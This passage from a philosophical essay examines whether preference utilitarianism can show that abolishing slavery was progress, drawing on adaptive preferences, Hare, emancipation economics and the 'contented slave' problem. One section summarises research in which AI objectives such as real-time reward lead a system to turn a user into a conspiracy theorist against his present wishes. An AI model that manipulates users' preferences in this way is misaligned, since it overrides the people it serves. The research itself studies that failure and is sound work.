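A compromise would give past preferences some weight, but less than present ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no justification for the discount. If satisfying a preference is valuable in itself, he argues, it cannot lose that value just because a present preference conflicts with it. He sees only one solution, which is to give up the idea that all satisfied preferences have the same kind of value. Each preference would then be judged separately, and some might not count because of what they are preferences for. That would let a judge dismiss a wish to own people, whoever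 held it and whenever. But he doubts that a utilitarian can accept this solution, and a neutral preferentist cannot, because it gives up neutrality.

### Improvement that never runs in a circle

Economists normally judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is difficult when the economy also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. His solution is to examine the steps that lead from one state to another. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005) defines an improvement as a change that is at least as good as the recent past by people's current preferences. When a change is abrupt, these are still the old preferences, because people have not had time to adjust.

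Philosophers usually call a preference adaptive if a person's limited options have shaped it. Von Weizsäcker uses the word for a general conservatism about consumption, in which people value what they have more than they would if they had something else. For example, if a woman who is used to tea prefers coffee, she will still prefer coffee once she is used to it. His theorem is that when preferences are adaptive, no series of improvements can lead back to its starting point.

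In the 2013 paper, von Weizsäcker's theorem also requires preferences to be continuous, so that tiny changes in what people consume do not cause sudden jumps, and non-satiated, so that people always want more. He adds a technical condition that he calls regularity. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) states that improvements never run in a circle if, and only if, preferences are adaptive.

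When tea and coffee are the only options, the tea drinker switches to coffee only if she prefers it while still used to tea. Habit then strengthens her preference, so switching back would make her worse off by her own standards. But a person who tires of whatever she has could keep switching forever and feel better off each time, as the woman in the marriage example could by repeatedly marrying and divorcing.

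Ruling out circles is useful, because a standard would be worthless if both abolition and its reversal counted as improvements for the same society. But it does not show which of the two changes is progress. If 90 of every 100 free adults favour whichever rule they live under, both abolishing slavery and restoring it go against most free adults' preferences at the time, so neither counts as an improvement when it happens. Von Weizsäcker recognises the general problem that people may prefer whichever of two states they are used to, and doubts that anyone can compare such states without a path of improvements between them.

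Opinion can also change before the law does, as it did in Britain. If most free people already oppose slavery, abolition counts as an improvement, and once they have grown used to freedom, restoring slavery does not. But if opinion in a free society turned towards slavery first, introducing slavery would count as an improvement and abolishing it later would not. In the basic model, only past consumption shapes preferences, so the model cannot account for the effect of petitions and pamphlets on opinion.

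Under this theory, slavery can end in two other ways. People who resist a change may accept it if it brings them a large enough gain, which is roughly what Parliament offered when it paid slave-owners £20 million. Reformers may also act against the majority and win its approval afterwards. Von Weizsäcker makes this point about new products that most citizens would have rejected in advance but are later glad to have. An antislavery minority could seize power, free everyone, and find a generation later that nearly all free people approve. A proslavery minority could restore slavery in the same way, or pay a free population to accept it.

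It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to laws at all. It concerns goods that people can consume in slightly larger or smaller amounts, whereas a society chooses among a few distinct legal regimes. With three regimes, adaptive preferences do allow a circle. Suppose the free population's rankings depend on the regime they live under:

- Under slavery, they rank apprenticeship first, slavery second and freedom third.
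- Under apprenticeship, they rank freedom first, apprenticeship second and slavery third.
- Under freedom, they rank slavery first, freedom second and apprenticeship third.

These rankings fit the definition of adaptive preferences, because people who want to move to another regime still prefer it to the old one after they arrive. Yet the society would go from slavery to apprenticeship, then to freedom, then back to slavery, and each step would be an improvement by the preferences people held at the time. Bykvist uses rankings of this form to show that preferences between lives can lead in a circle. Such strange preferences may not exist in any real society, but here we can rule them out only by their content, because their pattern satisfies the adaptive condition.

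### Eight objectives for changeable preferences

Computer scientists have asked a closely related question about what an AI system should do if its actions can change the preferences it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible objectives for such a system. In its simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob now never wants to see them and scores each exposure at −100. If the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would always want to see them and score each exposure at +100.

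Three of the objectives correspond fairly closely to ways of judging abolition:

- "Initial reward" scores everything by the preferences a person starts with. A system with this objective leaves the present Bob alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist it keeps him one. Judging a society by its earlier preferences similarly entrenches slavery in one place and freedom in another.
- "Real-time reward" scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, much as the diagonal rule lets each society judge itself. The first exposure costs 100 and the second gains 100, so from the third onwards the total is positive. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he now objects.
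- "ParetoUD" is a form of unanimity. It allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have, and then excludes any that another allowed policy improves on. In Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies. In the 90/10 case slavery would stay where it exists, and so would freedom.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either encourage influence that people may not want or are so cautious that the system often does nothing. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not that every possible objective must fail. They also suggest that their framework could cover a society's changing values as well as one person's.

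Carroll and colleagues come closest to the symmetry argument when they observe that, with a different story behind the same numbers, the influence in Bob's example may seem welcome instead of sinister. They conclude that the formal structure alone may sometimes fail to identify the right objective. For example, a planter might not want to read Mary Prince's book but be glad afterwards that he had. His scores could be exactly the same as Bob's, but most people would want the system to show him the book.

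Another of the eight objectives, "privileged reward", would allow that. The designer picks one set of preferences as correct and judges everything by it, which requires a moral judgment that the preferences do not supply. Later in 2024 Carroll co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which questions the reliance on preferences altogether.

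## Counting the preferences of the enslaved

A good reply for the normative preferentist is that the 90/10 example leaves out the people with the most at stake. She can say that abolition was progress because enslaved people had strong, stable preferences that the law had ignored.

Suppose the society also contains 50 enslaved people, who want freedom at both dates. At the earlier date 90 people favour slavery and 10 + 50 = 60 favour freedom. At the later date 10 favour slavery and 90 + 50 = 140 favour freedom. If everyone feels equally strongly, a judge who goes by earlier preferences must still prefer slavery. But enslaved people probably care more about slavery than free people do. If each of their preferences counts *w* times as much as a free person's, freedom wins at the earlier date when 10 + 50*w* exceeds 90, which means *w* is more than 1.6.

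| | Slavery | Freedom, at equal strength | Freedom, if the fifty count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition, earlier date | 90 | 60 | 110 |
| Abolition, later date | 10 | 140 | 190 |
| Restoration, earlier date | 10 | 140 | 190 |
| Restoration, later date | 90 | 60 | 110 |

In the society that restores slavery, the same fifty people start free, end enslaved and want freedom throughout. Once *w* passes 1.6, freedom wins at both dates in both societies, so abolition is an improvement and restoration is a decline. The judge reaches this result only by counting more people and taking account of how strongly they feel, without considering what anybody's preference is for.

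The symmetry argument still holds, because it covered only the moral preferences of free adults. A complete mirror society would also reverse the wishes of the fifty. They would want to be slaves, and a neutral judge would have to favour slavery. The reply therefore depends on the fact that enslaved people wanted to be free.

The threshold also depends on the number of enslaved people. If there are *n* of them for every 100 free people, and free opinion splits 90 to 10, the threshold is 80 divided by *n*. In the United States in 1860, enslaved people made up 13 per cent of the population, or about 15 for every 100 free people. If free opinion there had split 90 to 10, each enslaved person's preference would have had to count more than five times as much as a free person's.

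### Juba and Camaica

A verdict that depends on the number and strength of preferences could be reversed if the facts were different. R. M. Hare, a leading defender of preference utilitarianism, took up this problem in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd, 2013), a doctoral student's post in a forum thread about the article, quotes Hare's statement that people often say utilitarianism "must be an objectionable creed" because it could condone or even recommend slavery in some circumstances.

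*Slaves and Citizens* (2009), an article on Hare's argument, describes two neighbouring islands he imagined. On Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel or unusual punishments. On Camaica, people are free but poor, and they regularly try to become slaves. Hare concedes that it would be right not to abolish slavery in conditions like these.

A preferentist can hardly avoid Hare's concession. The behaviour of the Camaicans suggests that people in Juba are better off by their own standards than they would be if they were free and poor, so counting their preferences no longer helps the case for abolition. But the Camaicans presumably want to escape poverty, and they would surely rather have Juba's prosperity without becoming anyone's property. A preferentist can therefore rank a free and prosperous Juba above both islands. Hare's concession matters only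 if ending slavery would make Juba as poor as Camaica.

Hare thinks a real Juba is very unlikely. He argues that, given human nature, masters would not treat slaves humanely, and that owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' moral sense until the damage cancelled out any advantages of slavery. British experience supports him, because banning the slave trade did not improve conditions on the plantations as the abolitionists had expected.

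Hare accepts that his case has to rest on evidence of this kind. He says utilitarianism is "exposed to the facts", and a utilitarian has to show from history that slavery produces misery. Another contributor to the forum thread, posting as Hedonic Treader, found this absurd and compared it to holding a learned discussion about whether rape is wrong. The complaint has some force, since most people who condemn slavery do so without needing a study of its effects.

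Part of Hare's answer is that our intuition against slavery is the best one for us to have. A person with a settled revulsion against slavery will probably act better than one who weighs the preferences afresh each time, especially if he owns slaves and wants to justify keeping them. But this only explains why people should not keep reopening the question, and the intuition would still be wrong about Juba if Juba existed.

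Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes the same worry about killing. If killing is wrong only because of its effects, its wrongness depends on whether those effects occur, and even a very safe generalisation about them may fail in a particular case. Some dependence on the facts seems right, however, because the wrong of slavery must have something to do with what enslaved people suffer and lose, which historians and economists can study.

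### What slavery cost the enslaved

Any such study needs a way to compare one person's losses with another's gains. Mary Prince took great risks to become free, while most free people risked very little for their opinions about slavery. She plausibly cared more than five times as much as they did, but nobody can observe this directly. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, calls the claim that preferences can be measured on a common scale highly contentious, although he grants it for the sake of argument.

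Economists often use money as the common scale. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan 2025) uses it to estimate the economic gains from emancipation in the United States. Earlier economic historians had mostly studied slavery as a business, asking how profitable it was and how much of their output enslaved people received. Hornbeck and Logan also count the costs to enslaved people that their owners did not pay.

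Another forum contributor, DanielLC, had stated the basic idea. Some work is so unpleasant that an employer would have to pay people more than the work is worth, but an owner can force a slave to do it. Abolition therefore ends that work, while employers can still hire people for the rest.

In Hornbeck and Logan's model, freeing one person in 1860 lowers the value of her yearly output from $60 to $40, because free people work less intensely. It also lowers the cost of her labour to herself, from some larger amount, *c*, under slavery to the $40 for which she is willing to do it. Costs fall by *c* − 40 and output falls by 20, so the net gain is *c* − 60. The main difficulty is estimating *c*, which they do in several ways.

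The lowest estimate relies on what freed people did after emancipation. Landowners wanted them to keep working in gangs, the closely driven groups that had produced high yields under slavery. Contracts for gang labour paid about 2.5 times the ordinary rate, which puts the cost of the work to the worker at $100 a year. Such contracts were uncommon even at that rate. A higher estimate adds $80 for the hours outside work, since owners controlled those too.

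The baseline estimate uses the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people want for taking a small additional risk of death. Hornbeck and Logan set this value at 150 times a yearly income of $40, or $6,000, which equals $420 a year at 7 per cent interest. They note that many enslaved people risked death to escape slavery, but they do not claim that enslaved people would generally have preferred death to slavery.

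| Costs included | Cost to each enslaved person per year | Net gain per person | Gain for 4 million people | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang labour | $100 | $40 | $160 million | 4% |
| Gang labour and control of other hours | $180 | $120 | $480 million | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | $1.44 billion | 35% |

The range of 4 to 35 per cent is very wide. Hornbeck and Logan (2023) gave only the 35 per cent figure in the abstract of an earlier draft, but the later range better reflects how uncertain the result is. Even the lowest figure is larger than the economist Robert Fogel's estimate of the gains from the entire American railway network built by 1890.

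DeLong (2023) points out in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?* that these gains already take the owners' losses into account. An enslaved person received about $30 a year in food and other necessities, and her owner took about $30 in profit. Emancipation therefore cost him $30, while she gained $390 in the baseline estimate and $70 in the lowest. Enslaved people thus lost more than twice what their owners gained from slavery, even if the only cost we count is the intensity of the work.

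Using a different model, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) also find very large gains to enslaved people. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, they estimate that emancipation raised the welfare of the enslaved by roughly 1,200 per cent, lowered that of free workers by 0.7 per cent and eliminated slaveholders' profits. GDP rises by 9.1 per cent in their model, because many freed people leave farming and move north, whereas output falls in Hornbeck and Logan's model.

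A preferentist should still be careful with the dollar figures. Hornbeck and Logan add up dollars without deciding how much the well-being of owners should weigh against that of the enslaved. The value of a statistical life rises with income. Their baseline uses the $40 income of farm workers instead of the national average of $130, so it values an enslaved person's life at about three-tenths of the average American's. If we use the average income for everyone, the yearly cost of slavery rises from $420 to $1,365 per person. Hornbeck and Logan also report the larger gains that result. They leave out the benefits to later generations and, because they don't consider how slavery ended, the costs of the Civil War.

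Hornbeck and Logan's method allows for a case much like Juba. If owners had been able to extract enough from enslaved people to raise the average price of an enslaved person to $5,600, the owners' gains would have matched the losses of the enslaved, and slavery would have been economically efficient. The average price implied by their figures is about $430. Hornbeck and Logan say that efficient slavery would still have been morally wrong, which they can do because they treat economic surplus and morality as separate matters. A preferentist who bases morality on the same kind of sum cannot say this.

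### Owners and onlookers

Even a favourable sum includes the owner's $30, and many people will object that his profit should not count at all. Rosen (2005) reports Paul Kelly's similar criticism that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, rejected slavery but still recognised obligations to protect the masters' property. Kelly contrasts this with John Rawls's theory of justice, under which an institution that conflicts with basic principles of right has no claim to consideration. A preferentist cannot easily follow Rawls, because she has no principles of right that come before the count. She can reply that an owner's loss can be counted and still be outweighed, and that counting it may even explain why Parliament compensated owners, but she still has to explain why Parliament paid the enslaved nothing.

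The moral preferences of people who own no slaves cause more trouble. Suppose the free population is ten times larger, with 900 people in favour of slavery and 100 against, while the number of enslaved people stays at 50. For the total to oppose slavery, each enslaved person's preference must now count more than 16 times as much as a free person's, although nothing about their lives has changed. The case against slavery can reasonably depend on what slavery does to people, but it should not become weaker because more strangers approve of slavery.

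In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding "external" preferences, which are a person's preferences about what others should have rather than about her own life. Counting them is a form of double counting, he argued, because a person then gets extra weight whenever others want her to have what she wants. Excluding them removes the 900 supporters and the 100 opponents from the count, apart from any personal stake they have in slavery. The wish of the enslaved to be free is then weighed against the owners' wish for profit and service, and easily outweighs it on Hornbeck and Logan's figures.

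The filter is not strictly neutral, because it sorts preferences by what they are about. But it treats supporters and opponents of slavery alike, so it does not assume that either side is right. A drawback of excluding moral preferences is that satisfying the abolitionists' own moral wishes adds nothing to the total. Abolition still counts as an improvement, but the spread of antislavery opinion matters only because it helped bring abolition about.

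John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference utilitarianism, proposed a narrower filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it should not count a person's hostile feelings, although the person himself still counts. This filter would exclude the preference of an owner who enjoyed whipping people.

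Harsanyi's filter probably would not exclude the preference of an owner who only wants to make money. Such an owner bears enslaved people no ill will, and would buy a machine instead if it picked cotton more cheaply. John Stuart Mill thought such owners were not typical of the system. In an 1862 review that natcphd quotes, he argued that slavery's supporters valued it less for what it produced than for keeping prestige and power solely in slaveholders' hands. A wish to stand above other people is closer to the preferences Harsanyi excluded.

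Harsanyi could exclude any preference that requires the subjection of someone else. That would rule out the slave owner's preference for profit, but it would also make subjection wrong whatever the people involved preferred, so the theory would then rely on a moral standard other than preference. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, suggests a simpler treatment of perverse desires. If someone wants to torture a cat, we can describe the case as a conflict between his preference and the cat's. On that approach, the owner's wish for profit can stay in the sum, as long as the wishes of the people he owns are counted at full strength.

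### From moral judgment to equal counting

A planter would refuse to count enslaved people's preferences at full strength. Hare tried to show that the planter could not refuse this and still make moral judgments. According to *Richard M Hare*, a profile on utilitarianism.net, Hare took "slavery is wrong" to be a recommendation rather than a factual statement. He also held that all such recommendations, or prescriptions, express preferences, so his argument starts from a form of metaethical preferentism and tries to reach normative preferentism.

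The argument can be applied to John Wood, who refused to let Mary Prince buy her freedom:

1. If Wood judges that he ought to keep Prince enslaved, he is prescribing the same treatment in every exactly similar situation, including one in which he is in her position, with her body, character and desires.
2. If he fully understands how much she wants to be free, he will acquire an equally strong preference for being freed if he were in her position. Rabinowicz calls this principle Conditional Reflection, a name he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard.
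3. Wood now has a preference for keeping her and a preference for being freed in her place. He should weigh them as he would weigh any two conflicting preferences of his own.
4. If hers was stronger than his, he must judge that he ought to free her.

For each additional person, Wood gains another preference as strong as that person's own. If he weighs all these preferences together, he has to count everyone equally, as a preference utilitarian does.

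The third step is the problem, because Wood's preferences concern different situations and so do not conflict. He wants to keep Prince enslaved in the real world, and he wants to be freed in an imaginary world where he is Prince. Keeping her enslaved satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

Hare's remedy was for Wood to try extending one of his preferences to both situations and see whether it is stronger than the opposing preference there. This works for two people but not for more. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher wants to cycle to a meeting with a strength of 4, while two waiting students want him to drive, with strengths of 3 and 2. Together, the students' preferences outweigh his by 5 to 4. But when he imagines being each student in turn, he compares his preference for cycling with only one opposing preference at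 a time, and his is stronger both times. In the same way, an owner's preference could prevail over those of any number of enslaved people, provided that none of them felt as strongly as he did.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had earlier proposed a different repair. The teacher starts with the preferences +4, −3 and −2 for the three situations, and a moral judgment requires the same preference for all three. He should therefore change his preferences as little as possible to make them uniform. If we measure the change by straight-line distance, the closest uniform preference is the average, −1/3, so the teacher should drive, which agrees with preference utilitarianism.

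But the result depends on how we measure distance. Rabinowicz also considers adding up the changes in the separate preferences, and on that measure the uniform preference that requires the least total change may differ from the average. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, but the uniform preference that requires the least total change is 0, and it would still be 0 if the +6 were +600.

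The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on slavery. At the earlier date in our example, 90 people favour slavery at +1, 10 oppose it at −1 and 50 oppose it at −*w*. The average is negative when *w* exceeds 1.6. If we add up the changes instead, the answer is the middle value of the 150, which is +1 no matter how much the enslaved hate slavery. Rabinowicz admits that he cannot explain why the straight-line measure, which seems to reflect a concern for fairness, should be the one that yields the utilitarian answer.

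Other proposed repairs have their own difficulties. Ingmar Persson suggested that the person judging should pretend to have an equal chance of being anyone affected, as in a model by Harsanyi. This counts everyone's preferences equally, but Rabinowicz objects that premises we only pretend to accept cannot support a conclusion we really accept. Daniel Elstein suggested turning each preference into a universal prescription that can be outweighed by others, then weighing all the prescriptions together. Rabinowicz thinks this stays closer to Hare's own account, but he does not know what justifies the first step.

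The second step also has a problem. Someone can know that she would want to cause pain if she were a sadist without now wanting herself to cause pain in that case. Rabinowicz therefore thinks that Conditional Reflection needs some qualification. But an abolitionist and a planter could each use the same exception to avoid endorsing the preferences they would have in the other's place, by calling those preferences corrupt. Hare's argument was supposed to settle their disagreement without relying on either side's opinion of the other.

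### Who gets counted

If Hare's argument fails, counting everyone's preferences equally needs another basis. Neutrality about preference change does not provide one, since a neutral judge may still consider who holds a preference. A planter who counted only the preferences of free people could be neutral in this sense.

Frey separates utilitarianism's account of what is good from its rule about whose good to count. Classical utilitarians give equal weight to everyone affected. An ethical egoist may agree with them completely about what is good but count only his own good. So accepting that satisfied preferences are good does not settle whose preferences to count.

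Whether preferences favor equal counting depends on whose preferences we count. Suppose the 90 supporters of slavery want only free people's preferences to count, while the 10 opponents and the 50 enslaved people want everyone's to count. If only free people vote, exclusion wins by 90 to 10. If everyone votes, and the enslaved people's votes get double weight because they feel twice as strongly, inclusion wins by 110 to 90. Each way of counting supports the rule it already assumes, so we have to decide who counts before we can consult anyone's preferences about it.

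Zinke finds a similar gap elsewhere in preference utilitarianism. Many people think we should try to satisfy someone's existing preferences before we try to change them. Zinke argues that the theory gives no reason for this rule, which seems to depend on an outside value such as autonomy.

Equal counting is easier to defend than that. If satisfying a preference is good in itself, it should be good whoever has the preference, so the planter needs a reason for leaving some people out. He can't cite his workers' enslavement, because whether they should be enslaved is the question. But this defence assumes that satisfaction is good from everyone's point of view, not only good for the person who gets what she wants. A planter who cares only about his own side can reject that assumption without contradicting himself.

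Equal counting is therefore a moral principle that preferentists apply to people's preferences. A normative preferentist can accept this, since she may believe it is simply true that everyone's preferences matter equally. She can then say that the planter was wrong to leave enslaved people out of the count, and that free Britons improved morally as they began to include them. Someone who insists that preferences are the only moral standard cannot say this, because the planter had his own preference about who should count.

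## The contented slave

Counting the preferences of the enslaved has helped the case for abolition only because all fifty wanted to be free. Suppose some do not. Ruth, for example, was born on a plantation and has never lived anywhere else. She has seen free people in the nearby town, and she says, sincerely and without fear, that she does not want to be one of them.

Ruth is invented, and her case is not evidence about real slaves. Reports of their contentment often came from owners, or from slaves who risked a whipping if they answered differently, and the record of flight and revolt counts against them. A slave who never spoke of freedom may still have wanted it, since someone who has learned that nothing she does will change her situation may stop acting on a wish without losing it. But normative preferentism is a theory of what makes any outcome better, so it needs an acceptable answer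 about Ruth as well as about Mary Prince.

### Twenty-nine contented people

At the earlier date, 90 free people favour slavery and 10 favour freedom. Let each enslaved person's wish for freedom count five times as much as a free person's opinion, and let contentment like Ruth's count only once, because it is a mild preference.

If no enslaved person is content, freedom scores 260 and slavery 90. Each enslaved person who becomes content lowers freedom's score by five and raises slavery's by one. This narrows the gap of 170 by six, so slavery scores higher once 29 are content.

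| Contented people among the fifty | Freedom | Slavery | Slavery, if contentment counts for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 90 | 90 |
| 28 | 120 | 118 | 90 |
| 29 | 115 | 119 | 90 |
| 35 | 85 | 125 | 90 |
| 50 | 10 | 140 | 90 |

At the later date, free people's opinion has turned against slavery, and freedom wins by 195 to 39 with the same 29 people content. Earlier and later preferences therefore lead to opposite conclusions about abolition, as they did when we counted only free people.

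Owners could bring this about deliberately. Zinke points out that one can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference itself. A planter who raises children to be content with slavery uses the second method, which improves slavery's score without giving anyone anything they had wanted. A preferentist can't simply prohibit the method, because it sometimes seems right, as when a doctor helps an addict lose a craving.

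### Sour grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster raised this problem for every form of utilitarianism in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*. He asked why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if the wants come from "a process that preempts the choice". In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian has to say the fox loses nothing by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he won't get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

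Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that the person's preference depends on her belief that some options are closed to her, not on the qualities of the options she has. The process is unconscious and tends to go further than it needs to. The fox in the fable, for example, could have gone without the grapes and still thought them sweet. Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which someone knows that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. He thinks character planning is good for a person's autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way.

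Amartya Sen raises the broader problem that people who have been deprived for a long time often settle for small satisfactions and stop wishing for what seems out of reach. A count of their satisfied desires therefore understates how badly off they are. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes two people in the same objective situation who judge their lives very differently because one is happy with less. Sen proposes looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. By that measure, Ruth is as badly off as Prince, regardless of how she feels.

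The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further and lists the central capabilities that every society should secure. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) acknowledges that the list conflicts with many preferences women have had about their own lives, and with men's preferences about women. She holds that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She is judging what people want, so a neutral preferentist cannot adopt her view and has to look for a fault in how Ruth's preference arose.

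### Discounting contentment

One remedy is to give no weight to preferences formed without real alternatives. With 29 people content, this restores freedom's lead, by 115 to 90. But ignoring Ruth's contentment does not add a preference for freedom, so the remedy helps least where slavery has most shaped what people want. If 35 people are content, slavery wins by 90 to 85 even with their contentment ignored. If all fifty are, only the ten free dissenters remain on freedom's side.

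This reason for discounting a preference also applies to people who love freedom. Anne grew up free in Bristol, singing that Britons never shall be slaves. Nobody offered her any other life, and everyone around her taught her to despise slavery. If Ruth's preference counts for nothing because she had no alternative, neither does Anne's. Slave-owners could also use this kind of suspicion to dismiss what enslaved people wanted, as John Wood's wife did when she treated Mary Prince's wish for freedom as somebody else's idea.

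Elster's definition is narrower and handles Anne's case better. It depends on whether she has her preference *because* the other option is closed, which we can test by imagining that it opens. If Ruth would begin to want freedom once she believed she could have it, her contentment was sour grapes. Anne would probably not stop loving freedom if she learned that she could become a slave. The test separates the two women while applying the same standard to both, but only because of facts about them that could be different. If Ruth's contentment would survive the offer of freedom, and Anne praises independence only because nobody has offered to look after her, the test would count Ruth's preference and discount Anne's.

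Character planning is a further difficulty. Suppose Ruth once longed for freedom, saw that she would never have it, and patiently trained herself to stop wanting it, as Stoics such as Epictetus, himself a former slave, advised. Her contentment is then deliberate, so anyone who follows Elster should count it in full, and 29 slaves like her would be enough to make the sum favour slavery. But a plantation is surely no better because its slaves have had to train themselves out of wanting freedom.

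It is also unclear why an unconscious origin should count against a preference. Elster treats as autonomous whatever desires are left after we remove those produced by faulty mechanisms. Colburn objects that we must know what is wrong with a mechanism before we can remove its products. The problem can't be that the mechanism is unconscious, since most preferences for food and sleep arise without conscious planning. He argues instead that adaptive preferences depend on "covert influence", an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted that he does so only because they are out of reach. On Colburn's view, a person with such a preference has not decided on it for herself.

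Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. The reverse case supports his reply. Anne might love freedom partly because it flatters her to think that free people are superior, a cause she would be embarrassed to recognise. Few people would conclude from this that she has no real interest in staying free.

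### After living both ways

Another remedy is to ask what Ruth would choose if she had experienced both lives. If all 29 contented people would choose freedom after five years of it, the judge can replace their contentment with a wish for freedom. If she gives that wish the usual weight of five, freedom wins by 260 to 90. Discounting could not do this, because it only removed preferences from the sum.

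But the order of the two lives may affect the answer. Ruth would have been a slave first and then free. If people come to value whatever they have, as von Weizsäcker assumes in his proof that improvements never run in a circle, her choice of freedom may show only that she has become used to it. Testing the reverse order would require Anne to spend five years as a slave and then choose. If she chose slavery while Ruth chose freedom, the test would merely favour whichever life came last.

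A fair version of the test would require the same answer in both orders. If Ruth and Anne both chose freedom, habit could not explain their choice, and the judge would have a reason to favour freedom that did not depend on its content. Real slavery provides some evidence for the less favourable order, because many of the people shipped across the Atlantic had been free before, and some fled or rebelled. This seems the most promising way for a preferentist to deal with contentment, but it works only if the two orders agree.

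Even when they agree, it is not obvious that the later choice should overrule the earlier one. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person when judged from one point in time and unobjectionable when judged from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. Ruth may come to regard her old contentment as a misfortune only after she has lived in freedom. A judge who always sides with the later Ruth gives extra weight to preferences acquired through change, and would also have to side with the later preferences of someone whom an experience had made content with slavery.

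### Wanting to want freedom

People also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish he didn't. Ruth might be content but wish she could care about freedom. A preferentist could then discount her contentment because Ruth herself rejects it. This remedy would not require anyone else to decide what Ruth should want. It resembles the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them.

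But circumstances shape these higher-order preferences too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. If her higher-order preference takes priority, she should suppress her reluctance, even though it seems to be the more independent part of her. Similarly, an enslaved woman could want to run away and feel ashamed of wanting to. The remedy would then discount her wish for freedom.

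Two years before his reply to Colburn, Bruckner published a more general defense of adaptive preferences. He argued that many preferences other philosophers had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A man with a bad knee who gives up football and comes to prefer chess need not be deceiving himself. On Bruckner's account, whether an adaptive preference is worth pursuing depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection. The reflection has to meet some standard, because people can endorse irrational preferences, but he thinks requiring complete information about the alternatives would be too demanding.

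His standard treats Ruth and Anne alike but gives no particular support to abolition. Anne will probably endorse her love of freedom, but Ruth may endorse her contentment just as calmly. If 29 people did as Ruth does, the earlier sum would still favour slavery.

### Who decides that Ruth is mistaken

Bruckner's view does at least take Ruth's opinion of her own life seriously. Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about oppression and international development, uses the term "adaptive preferences" for cases in which people perpetuate their own oppression or content themselves with it. Khader warns in *Adaptive preferences* that defining such preferences as failures of autonomy is especially likely to make others discount what deprived people say about their own lives. A reformer who has decided that Ruth's contentment is not her own may also ignore her when she says she fears losing her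 cabin or being parted from her sister, though she could be right about both dangers even if she is wrong about freedom.

Many people with no theoretical commitment are also reluctant to treat the oppressed as deceived. *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* reports a survey about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought she had adapted to her situation, and they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and reflective of who she was. They may be wrong, but a preferentist who says Ruth's preference is not really hers can't claim to be reporting common sense.

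Khader thinks we can instead define adaptive preferences by their relation to well-being, understood in a way that allows for cultural variation. We could then say that Ruth is badly off without saying that her mind is defective. Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), takes no position on whether the usual examples are a problem, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Ruth's case fits his view. It is disturbing because she accepts a life in which her owner can whip her and sell her children, and it would be hardly less disturbing if she had been born with that attitude. But condemning slavery on this ground means judging what Ruth accepts, which neutrality forbids.

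### What Ruth would lose

A neutral preferentist can also reply without challenging Ruth's contentment. The sum of 119 to 115 counts it as support for slavery in general, but Ruth said only that she does not want freedom for herself. Her preference gives no reason to keep the other 21 enslaved.

Abolition also need not change much for her. She can go on living in the same cabin and doing the same work if her former owner will keep her on. If she is equally happy with that, she loses nothing. If we also exclude free people's opinions about how others should live, only the interests of the people who want to leave and of their owners remain. On Hornbeck and Logan's lowest estimate, each person who leaves gains $70 a year and the owner loses $30, so the gains from abolition exceed the losses even if only one person wants to leave.

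This reply also explains why restoring slavery with the consent of the contented would not be an equally good reform. A free person who wants to serve a master can do so and stop when she changes her mind, whereas a slave cannot leave. Free service therefore lets people act on a change of preference in either direction, and a preferentist can value it for that without deciding which preference is better.

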